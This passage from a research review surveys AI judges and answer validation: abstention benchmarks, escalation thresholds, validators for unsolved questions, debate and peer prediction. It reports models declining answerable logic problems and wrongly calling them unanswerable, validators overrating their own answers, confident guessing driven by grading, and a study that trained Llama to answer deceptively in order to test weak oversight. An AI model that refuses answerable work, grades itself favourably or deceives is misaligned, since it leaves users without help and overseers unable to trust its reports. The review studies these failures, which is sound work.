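Most of the evidence concerns models answering questions rather than judging other models' answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, including maths and science problems stripped of the information needed to solve them. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and they also abstained less on maths and science questions.

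The models did comparatively well on questions that have no agreed answer, the category closest to new science. This is encouraging, but many such questions probably look unanswerable, whereas the claim about last week's superconductor looks like an ordinary statement of fact. On one set of questions about events after their training, the models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less. The models in the study are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions.

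Models can also abstain too readily. The current version of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three small 2026 models on logic problems with a definite true or false answer. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding it to four-option exam questions made little difference. The effect on logic problems persisted when the options were relabelled A, B and C, so the true/false format was not the cause. Logic problems may be more affected because their premises can leave a conclusion open, which makes a third option more plausible than on an exam question.

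Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate the form of abstention without being genuinely uncertain. Their data also allow a milder interpretation, because the models did abstain on harder problems. When required to answer those problems, they were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 79% across all the problems and 50% for guessing. Under the penalties above, a judge that is 66% sure a claim is correct should abstain. The models' explanations were much less reliable, since they described the problem as objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of these abstentions.

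A judge that can answer "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell" faces a similar choice, although this experiment did not involve judging. A developer who adds "cannot tell" should check how often the judge uses it on claims it can grade correctly when limited to "pass" or "fail".

Models also make the opposite error of answering when they should decline. US courts often cite an earlier case with a short summary of what it decided. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, had models pick the right summary from five candidates or answer that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right summary with one from another case. General-purpose language models still picked a summary in 38% to 86% of those items. In a 1,000-item pilot, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. It picked a summary in 60% of the items with no correct one, and its confidence in those choices averaged 91%,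 above the 87.5% threshold for acceptance.

This task involves answering rather than judging, it lies outside science, and the models ran at low reasoning settings. But checking whether a source supports a statement is close to what a judge does when it grades a cited claim, and the models had an explicit way to decline. Treating every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention cut wrong choices considerably, although a developer needs labelled data to find such a threshold.

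Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a summary in only 30% of the items without a correct one, but it abstained on 26% of the items that did have one. In a second approach, Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model gave the same answer. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio for legal research, and a developer who grades scientific claims will probably have to guess at it too.

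Confidence is also a poorer guide when the uncertainty comes from something other than missing knowledge. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared 16 measures of an answering model's confidence, scoring each on how well it picked out bad answers, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. One measure, asking the model how sure it was, scored 0.61 on questions with one correct answer and 0.26 on questions with several. Contested findings may cause a similar problem, since a judge's low confidence could mean that it lacks evidence or that it has plenty of evidence on both sides.

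### Escalation with a statistical guarantee

A developer can avoid relying on the confidence figures by testing thresholds on cases with known answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this for judges that choose the better of two responses. The developer sets an acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%, and collects a few hundred pairs labelled with human preferences. The procedure then has four steps.

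1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence on every pair.
2. Starting from a very strict threshold, the developer counts how many verdicts pass it and how many of those are wrong.
3. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample.
4. If the limit is below 10%, the developer tries a slightly looser threshold, and stops before the first one that fails.

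The method needs so many labels because it has to allow for luck. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on 59 labelled cases. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this happening would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. With 58 cases, the chance would be slightly over 5%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 cases without a mistake, and a single error would raise the number required.

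Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now obsolete. With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot conversations, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% success rate they had specified. When they simply accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its stated confidence was above 85%, the system judged 95.2% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits.

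A better confidence measure increases coverage. Jung and colleagues showed the judge examples of preferences from several annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced GPT-4's calibration error on one set of chat responses from 0.217 to 0.095.

The guarantee concerns agreement with human raters rather than ground truth, as do those of two successors. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted pairwise comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several responses to a shortlist, then picks one only if it can certify the choice.

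Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, extend the method to factual correctness. Their judge first grades an answer from memory. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and grades again, and if it is still not confident enough, it abstains. They set both confidence thresholds using labelled answers to general-knowledge questions. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the largest judge they tested, Qwen3-14B, gave a verdict on about 45% of the answers from one question set without searching. They report that the error rate stayed within the limit and that the two-stage judge gave verdicts on substantially more answers than either stage alone.

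The proof by Badshah and colleagues covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their basic procedure tries many pairs on the same labelled answers and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Some pairs will pass by luck, and the search is more likely to select them. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs.

The guarantee also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a judge accepts 80 false ones and rejects the rest, it makes 180 mistakes. That 18% error rate satisfies a 20% limit even though every claim the judge accepted is false. A developer who cares mainly about false positives should set a separate limit on the error rate among accepted claims, which requires enough labelled cases among them.

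### Why a threshold may not carry over to new science

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by taking the labelled responses from one group of models and the test responses from another. The guarantee held, but the questions were still ordinary chat requests. Changing the model can still cause problems, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing one measurement of a judge's error rates for several models can distort comparisons between them.

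A judge that moves from exam questions to new science faces different questions and usually a different base rate. Suppose it is calibrated on exam answers, half of which are right. When it states 90%, the odds that the answer is right are 9:1. The odds were 1:1 beforehand, so the judge's evidence multiplied them by nine. Now suppose it has equally strong evidence for a new hypothesis from a batch in which 10% are true. That evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. But the judge, still calibrated for exam answers, states 90% and accepts it. The expected penalty is 2, four times the penalty for abstaining.

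A developer who knew the base rate could correct for this, but nobody knows what share of new hypotheses is true. The example also assumes that the judge's evidence is as good as before, which the finance test gives reason to doubt.

A developer also cannot repair the calibration by studying the judge's scores on the new claims. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without labels on the new material or an assumption about how it relates to the old, no method can guarantee calibration. For example, suppose a judge gives every hypothesis in a batch the same score, and either 10% or 60% of the hypotheses are true. The claims and scores look identical in both cases, so a correction made without labels must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

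One set of experiments covered 13 judges and eight familiar tasks such as school maths, summaries and code. A standard correction fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a correction fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. These percentages are rough, because the test sets were small and most of the judges were weak, but they suggest that a few labels from the relevant task are more useful than many from a different one. For unconfirmed results, even 16 relevant labels may not exist. The closest substitute is probably a set of claims that were open when the judge's training ended and that experiments have since settled, though this set would over-represent claims that are easy to settle.

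*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested thresholds for decision models on material that differed from the labelled cases. With a permitted error rate of 10%, one version answered about a third of the cases and had an average error rate of 5.2%, but it exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests. A 5% limit was often impossible to certify even on familiar material. In four of six runs with one model, no threshold passed, because with 60 to 350 labelled cases the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3%. Without a certified threshold, a developer must send every claim elsewhere.

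### Does training teach judges to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how tests grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is the better choice whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines grade this way, and the tenth gives partial credit for abstaining.

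They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

The argument is about incentives, so it applies to any judge trained with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for anything else. Such training never favours answering "cannot tell" over guessing. The incentive to guess is even stronger for a judge than for a model asked for a stranger's birthday, because a judge that guesses between pass and fail can expect at least half the available reward, while a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

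It is less certain that this explains the overconfidence of actual judges, since Kalai and colleagues didn't test any. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some support from models that answer questions. In one model family whose training stages they could compare, the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, reduced abstention. But Ling and colleagues found that training small models to follow instructions increased unnecessary abstention. How much a model learns to abstain therefore depends on its training examples and rewards, and right-or-wrong grading is only one influence.

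A developer can set the reward to reflect how bad each outcome is. Deducting 4 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0.5 for an abstention gives a judge the thresholds of 87.5% and 50% derived above. A developer can instead reward the judge's stated probability with the Brier score and apply the thresholds afterwards, so that they can change without retraining. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, describes a similar approach, training the model so that its probabilities match outcomes. Jev was the most cautious model in Demir's test, but two of the other three decision models picked a summary in more than half of the items that had no correct one, so returning probabilities doesn't by itself make a model cautious. Both kinds of reward require a label for every training claim, so a developer can use them to train the judge only on claims that someone has already settled.

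## Can answers be screened when nobody knows the correct one?

Some researchers have tried to screen answers to open questions, even without settled claims on which to train or calibrate a judge. A screen is useful if it removes enough wrong answers that experts have time to read the rest, even if it doesn't prove that any answer is right.

### Five hundred unanswered questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 500 questions that had no answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. One asks whether the plane can be covered in two colours so that every disk of radius 1 is exactly half one colour and half the other. A suitable chessboard pattern does this for squares, but nobody on the site had an answer for disks. Another asks for the title of a short story about an assassin released from a prison planet.

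The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions. Simple rules removed any that were less than two years old, had few views or votes, or had any replies, which left 33,916. GPT-4o then attempted each question, and o4-mini assessed whether the question was clear, difficult and could be answered objectively. Human reviewers chose the final 500 from the remaining 7,685. On the busiest sites, they mostly took the questions with the most votes. Most of the 500 are mathematical, with 349 coming from two mathematics sites and a theoretical computer science site. Some may have gone unanswered for lack of attention rather than because they were hard. The researchers solved one while checking answers, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

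Because there are no reference answers, Nie and colleagues built judges, which they call validators, from checks that need only the question and the answer. Their standard validator has three stages:

1. **Cycle consistency.** A model infers from the answer what the question must have been, then compares its guess with the real question. This can catch an answer to some other, easier question.
2. **Facts and logic.** The model looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
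3. **Correctness.** The model decides whether the answer is accurate and complete.

The model runs each of the three checks three times, and an answer passes only if all nine verdicts are favourable. A wrong proof could still pass if it stays on topic and its error is hard to spot.

### Testing the screen on an exam

Unsolved questions have no known answers, so Nie and colleagues measured the validators' errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with answers supplied by experts. They hid those answers from the validators and used them only to score the verdicts.

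Two findings suggested that the results would carry over to questions with no known answer. First, as models improved, their ability to validate answers to the exam grew faster than their ability to answer it. The model o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. This comparison makes validation look better than it was, because most of the answers were wrong and a validator that rejected them all would have been right more than 65% of the time. The second finding is more persuasive, because it comes from 30 Stack Exchange questions that did have accepted answers, on which the validators performed much as they had on the exam.

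The main test used 500 answers, 100 from each of five models, and 65 of the 500 were right. The following counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Validator | Right answers accepted (of 65) | Wrong answers accepted (of 435) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, plain request for a verdict | 63 | 378 | 14% | 24.0% |
| o3-mini, correctness check, five runs must all accept | 61 | 331 | 16% | 33.0% |
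| Debate between three models | 23 | 70 | 25% | 77.6% |
| Five models, correctness check, all must accept | 21 | 63 | 25% | 78.6% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 16 | 24 | 40% | 85.4% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | – | 87.0% |

The best validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and missed 49 other correct answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

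The validator could still save experts a lot of work. They would read only two or three answers for each right one they found, instead of about eight. But they would lose three quarters of the right answers, which is a serious loss if one of them solves an open problem. The 40% figure is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and it is probably a little too high, since it is the best result from 43 validators that the researchers tried on the exam.

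Making a validator stricter didn't reliably make it more precise. When o3 ran the three-stage validator alone, increasing the runs of each check from three to five lowered precision from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%, because the extra runs removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

### Why a rare right answer is hard to find

As in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. The exact relationship is:

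right accepted / wrong accepted = (right / wrong before screening) × (recall / share of wrong answers accepted)

The best validator accepted 24.6% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones, so the last factor is about 4.5. Before screening, the ratio of right to wrong answers was 65 to 435, or 0.15. Multiplying the two gives 0.67, the ratio of the 16 right answers to the 24 wrong ones that the validator accepted.

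The same validator would have a precision of 19% at a base rate of 5%, and about 4% at a base rate of 1%. At the 1% base rate, experts would read about 23 accepted answers for each correct one.

When the base rate is low, high precision requires a very low false positive rate. To reach 90% precision on the exam while accepting 16 right answers, the best validator could have accepted only one of the 435 wrong ones. This is also why simply asking for a verdict achieves so little. When o3-mini accepted 441 of the 500 answers, its precision was 14%, barely above the base rate of 13%.

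### What happened on the real questions

Nie and colleagues used the three-stage, o3-only validator, which had 31% precision on the exam, to screen answers to the 500 unsolved questions. Eight models attempted the questions, and 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Experts, including some of the people who had originally asked the questions, checked answers to 91 of the 144 and found a correct answer to 10, or 11%. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing.

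The true share is probably somewhat higher than 11%. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm that it is right, so the unchecked answers may be right more often than the checked ones. A common failure was citing references that don't exist. The validator missed these because it used models that reason well but don't specialise in searching the web. A search tool might have caught many of them.

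The validator's error rates changed between the exam and the unsolved questions. On the exam, the o3 validator accepted 11% of wrong answers and a larger share of right ones. Four of the eight models had also supplied answers for the exam test. If the error rates had stayed the same, more than 11% of these models' 2,000 answers to the unsolved questions would have passed, but only 5% did. The validator was therefore at least twice as strict on the unsolved questions. Its recall may also have dropped, but measuring that would require knowing which rejected answers were right.

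A small check compared the validator with human reviewers on 25 of the real questions. Both rejected every answer from three of the four models tested. This agreement is weak evidence of the validator's accuracy, because a validator that rejects everything would have matched the reviewers just as well. On the answers from the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator passed three and the reviewers passed one.

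Simple validators also favoured certain models. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers much more than other models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The three-stage o3 validator removed most of this bias. Nie and colleagues also ranked five models with six different validators, and four of the five ranked first with at least one validator. Only the strongest validator's ranking agreed with the ground truth. On unsolved questions, developers have no ground truth for choosing between these rankings, and the researchers advise against building leaderboards from validators' judgments.

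The platform has made little progress since. By June 2026, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page had added GPT-5 and K2-Think. GPT-5's answers passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model's, and K2-Think's passed on none. None of GPT-5's answers had been confirmed, and models had still solved only 10 questions in total. But UQ labels some passing answers as needing human verification, so it may be that nobody has checked GPT-5's. The leaderboard has no results for the leading models of 2026, which would presumably solve more questions and raise the base rate.

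### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

A validator reads an answer and looks for faults. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test whether the answer is useful. They give a solver model a hard question and a candidate solution, then ask it to solve a related question whose answer they know. If the candidate contains a working method, the solver should do better on the related question. The score is

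utility = correct attempts at the related questions / all attempts at them

They compare this with how mathematicians treat the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers. Mathematicians take it seriously partly because so many other results follow from it.

One of the questions asks for a number associated with the Coxeter group D₈, an algebraic structure. The number equals the count of certain subsets called left cells, which is 11,504. One wrong solution correctly reduces the problem to counting left cells, but then counts a different kind of object by mistake and gets 170. A related question asks for the same number for another group, E₇. Suppose the solver gets 40 of 64 attempts at the E₇ question right after reading the correct D₈ solution. After reading the wrong one, it tends to count the wrong objects again and gets only 10 right. The utilities are then 0.63 and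 0.16, and computing them doesn't require knowing the answer for D₈.

The test set contained 70 research-level problems by university mathematicians, plus 122 variants. Each original problem had ten candidate solutions, one by the expert and nine by models, and five of the ten were correct. Son and colleagues used the same four models as solvers and as ordinary judges that gave marks from 1 to 10. They allowed 64 runs in each role so that the new method wouldn't score better merely by using more computation.

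The advantage of utility over the judge's marks depends considerably on the model. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was right 76% of the time by utility and 67% by the judge's marks. Using utility also raised the chance that a right solution outscored a wrong one from 71% to 80%. With the largest Qwen model, that chance rose only from 69% to 71%, and the judge was better than utility at getting right solutions into the top five.

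The difference was largest for the experts' own solutions. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one for only 49% of the problems, compared with 83% for utility. Son and colleagues attribute this to style, since experts often write tersely and judges favour long, conventionally formatted answers. They also examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average with the judge but below average on utility. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, which gives a solver little to work with but can still look polished to a judge. Incorrect reasoning appeared in 77, and many solutions had both faults.

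The method depends on finding related questions of the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the solver succeeds whatever it has read, and if they are too hard, it always fails. On easier, competition-level problems, the judge's top choice was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for utility's. Good related questions are also expensive, and the researchers paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. They tried generating related questions automatically and keeping those on which three leading models gave the same answer. Utility again did better than the judge, but an AI judge had also labeled which candidates were right in that experiment, so the result is only weak evidence that utility identifies correct answers.

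Utility can also rank candidates incorrectly. A sound method with an error in its last line may help the solver almost as much as a correct solution, while a correct number with no working may not help at all. Half of the candidates in the main test were correct, a far higher share than among answers to unsolved questions. If every candidate is wrong, ranking by utility still puts one of them first. Son and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on open problems or outside mathematics.

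In this method, it is easy to compare the solver's answers with known ones but hard to find a known case where the new idea should apply. A proposed explanation of superconductivity might be tested on compounds that laboratories have already measured, but a solver can't apply the bare claim that a new compound superconducts to any other compound.

### Letting critics look for the mistake

A specific objection can be much easier to check than a whole argument. A judge may be unable to follow a 50-page proof, but if a critic claims that step 12 divides by zero, the judge only has to check step 12. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to build a test in which an answer counts as correct if no critic can show a judge a specific error in it. The critic must supply evidence such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction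 between two lines, and the judge must be able to check it from a short extract.

Models also write the questions, so the procedure has to filter out bad ones:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models may attack either one, and a single successful objection removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question.
3. The question's author accepts this answer or objects to a specific point. It can also object that a crucial step is missing or too obscure to check, so an answerer can't escape criticism by leaving out the difficult part.
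4. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each.
5. Models not involved in the dispute vote on it. If they aren't unanimous, people decide.

Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models on 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics, producing 2,464 answers. The people who settled disputes had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours on the work. The models' ranking correlated closely (0.85) with their ranking on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with known answers.

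Weak models were good enough to settle disputes. Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn, including GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering. The models' verdicts mostly matched the human ones, and the rankings hardly changed. This is an exception to the finding that judges do badly on questions they can't answer, but the judge here decides only whether a particular objection holds.

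A stable ranking doesn't show that every surviving answer is right. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check whether pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4%) did, so at least one answer in each of those 160 must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This is encouraging, but the check can't detect errors that models share, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

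The method also assumes that a wrong answer contains an error someone can point to. This is mostly true in mathematics and programming. But a report that a compound superconducts could have careful methods, correct arithmetic and no contradictions, and still be wrong because of an impurity in the sample. A critic could suggest the impurity, but the judge couldn't confirm it from an extract, because that would take another measurement.

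### Debate with a weak judge

Debate is an older form of the same idea, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) review experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after hearing two debaters than after hearing one adviser randomly assigned to defend a right or wrong answer. Judges also did better when the debaters were stronger. Recchia and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold on harder problems, where a debater with the right answer may rely on intuition and struggle to explain why the answer is right.

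The debate in Nie and colleagues' exam test modestly supports that worry. It accepted 93 answers, of which 23 were right, about the same precision as a unanimous vote of five models. This was only one debate format, run with 2025 models, and the paper doesn't examine why it did no better than the vote.

Yes-or-no results can also make debate look better than it is. Suppose a program gives the wrong output because it skips the last item in a list. A debater falsely blames a sorting error, and the judge rejects the program. The verdict is correct, but the judge has accepted a false argument and might also accept one against a correct program.

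Recchia and colleagues collected solutions that would expose this problem, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Many of the flawed solutions come with an expert's description of the error. The researchers give a model separate scores for recognising that a solution is flawed and for identifying the same error as the expert. One group of programming examples consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A debate judge would have to do well on both scores before its verdicts on harder questions deserved much trust.

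### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The methods covered so far all need someone to check at least part of the subject matter. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It scores each answer by how well it helps to predict the answers of other people or models.

In a presentation of the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but going around the large circle adds a turn. The same problem appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and the test's writers got the answer wrong.

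If most people say 3, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Now suppose everyone also has to predict what someone else will say.

| | Own answer | Prediction of the other's answer | Was the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Bob | 3 | 3 | No |

Alice knows both the correct answer and the usual mistake, so she can predict Bob's answer, but Bob can't predict hers because he doesn't know about the extra turn. The method therefore rates Alice as better informed, even if the person running it doesn't know how circles roll.

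People can lie about their answers while making honest predictions, so the full method asks only for answers. A separate model, called the expert, does the predicting. It estimates how likely Bob's answer was before and after it reads Alice's. Alice's score for helping to predict Bob is

score = log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If her answer raises the probability of Bob's from 0.2 to 0.4, she scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, she scores −0.69. The method adds up her scores over all the other participants.

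Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium leaves any participant better off. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied, but neither proof covers collusion.

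In the main experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size, yet this training worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge about 50 times larger than the expert. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

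These are impressive results for catching models that hide what they know. But the questions came from exams in 85 subjects, whereas in new science an honest model may not know the answer. The proof shows that participants should report what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong.

The method also has a weakness that matters particularly for discoveries. If Alice knows something that has no bearing on anyone else's answer, reporting it doesn't help the expert predict those answers, so she gets no reward for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the pool so large that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they describe this as a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

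### When the models share a mistake

Many of these methods treat agreement between models or repeated runs as evidence. Agreement is strong evidence only if the errors are largely independent. Suppose three validators each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2³). If they all accept the same wrong answers, the figure is 20%, the same as for one validator.

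The exam test by Nie and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. In one run of the correctness check, o3-mini accepted 356 of the 435 wrong answers. If its errors had been independent between runs, only about 160 wrong answers would have passed all five runs. Instead, 331 did, because o3-mini usually accepted a wrong answer again if it had accepted it once. When five different models did the check, only 63 wrong answers passed all five. This suggests that using different models helps, but part of the drop may be due to o3, which was one of the five and is much stricter than o3-mini.

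Different models can also share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. Consider ten models that report a physical constant. Nine give an outdated value from textbooks, and one gives a correct new measurement. The expert in a peer-prediction scheme initially thinks each value equally likely. Reading one report raises the probability that another model gives the same value from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of the other value to 0.2. The scores are then:

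- each model with the outdated value: 8 × log(0.8/0.5) + log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 2.8
- the model with the correct value: 9 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −8.2

The correct model gets the lowest score. The proof still holds, because it concerns what a participant can expect before it sees the other reports, given beliefs that everyone shares. But if the correct model knows that the others haven't seen the new measurement, it no longer shares their beliefs, and it could raise its score by reporting the outdated value. It might do better with a full explanation, such as "the new value replaces the one in the textbooks", which, unlike a bare number, would help the expert predict what the other models would say.

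If critics all believe the outdated value, they will likewise accept answers that use it and may object to the correct one, and a judge with the same belief may uphold the objection. Consequence-based scoring is better protected if the answers to its related questions come from a proof or a measurement. The automatic version, which keeps questions on which three models agree, is less protected.

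## Can a judge grade soundness and novelty when it cannot grade truth?

When an AI judge can't tell whether a claim is true, a developer can ask it to grade the soundness of the work instead. Human reviewers of scientific papers do this routinely, because they can't repeat most of the experiments they read about. They ask whether the design could have tested the claim, whether the statistics are consistent, whether the cited sources exist and support the text, and whether the paper states how uncertain its conclusion is. A judge given these questions as criteria can grade a new result before anyone knows whether it is right.

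### One claim, six criteria

Consider an invented report on perovskite solar cells: "Adding a new salt to the light-absorbing layer raises efficiency. Twenty cells with the salt averaged 19.0% and twenty without it averaged 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points in each group (p = 0.01)." The report cites an earlier paper for the statement that the salt repairs defects in the crystal. Nobody else has tried the salt, so there is no reference answer for whether it works. Six criteria can replace "the claim is accurate":

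| Criterion | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The two groups of cells differed only in the salt. | The text |
| 2. The averages, spread, sample sizes and p-value agree with one another. | The text and a calculation |
| 3. The conclusion claims no more than forty cells can show, and states the uncertainty. | The text |
| 4. The cited paper exists and its journal has not retracted it. | Outside data: a search and a list of retractions |
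| 5. The cited paper supports the statement about defects. | Outside data: the paper itself |
| 6. The efficiency measurement avoids the errors common with this type of cell. | Field knowledge |

Checking the second criterion takes only arithmetic. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2.0 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.63 points, so the reported difference of 1.0 point is 1.58 standard errors. If the salt did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up about 12% of the time, so the p-value should be about 0.12, and the report fails this criterion. A judge can find this fault without knowing anything about perovskites, but the fault doesn't show that the salt is useless.

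The sixth criterion has the same problem as "the claim is accurate". The measured efficiency of a perovskite cell can depend on whether the voltage sweeps up or down, and a judge without this knowledge will pass a report that gives only the better figure. A specialist can write the criterion to require the efficiency for both sweep directions, but for a new technique there may be nobody who knows which errors to check for.

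Incomplete outside data can also mislead a judge. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a later one has replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and sometimes also an entry from a register of replacements. Without the register, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers deleted those 24 replacements from the register, so that the old standards appeared to be in force, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Warning the judges that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for both models. Lists of retracted papers also have gaps, so a judge for the fourth criterion probably needs the same warning.

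### Can a judge recognise an unsound design?

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment can test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. They used papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall quality. They kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed and dropped those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. Twelve models had to distinguish the resulting 641 sound proposals from the 458 unsound ones. In a second, stricter prompt, the researchers told the models to label a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

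| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Average of twelve models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved three quarters of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt mostly made them reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. On average, the gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the models were no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its gap widened from 25 to 39 points.

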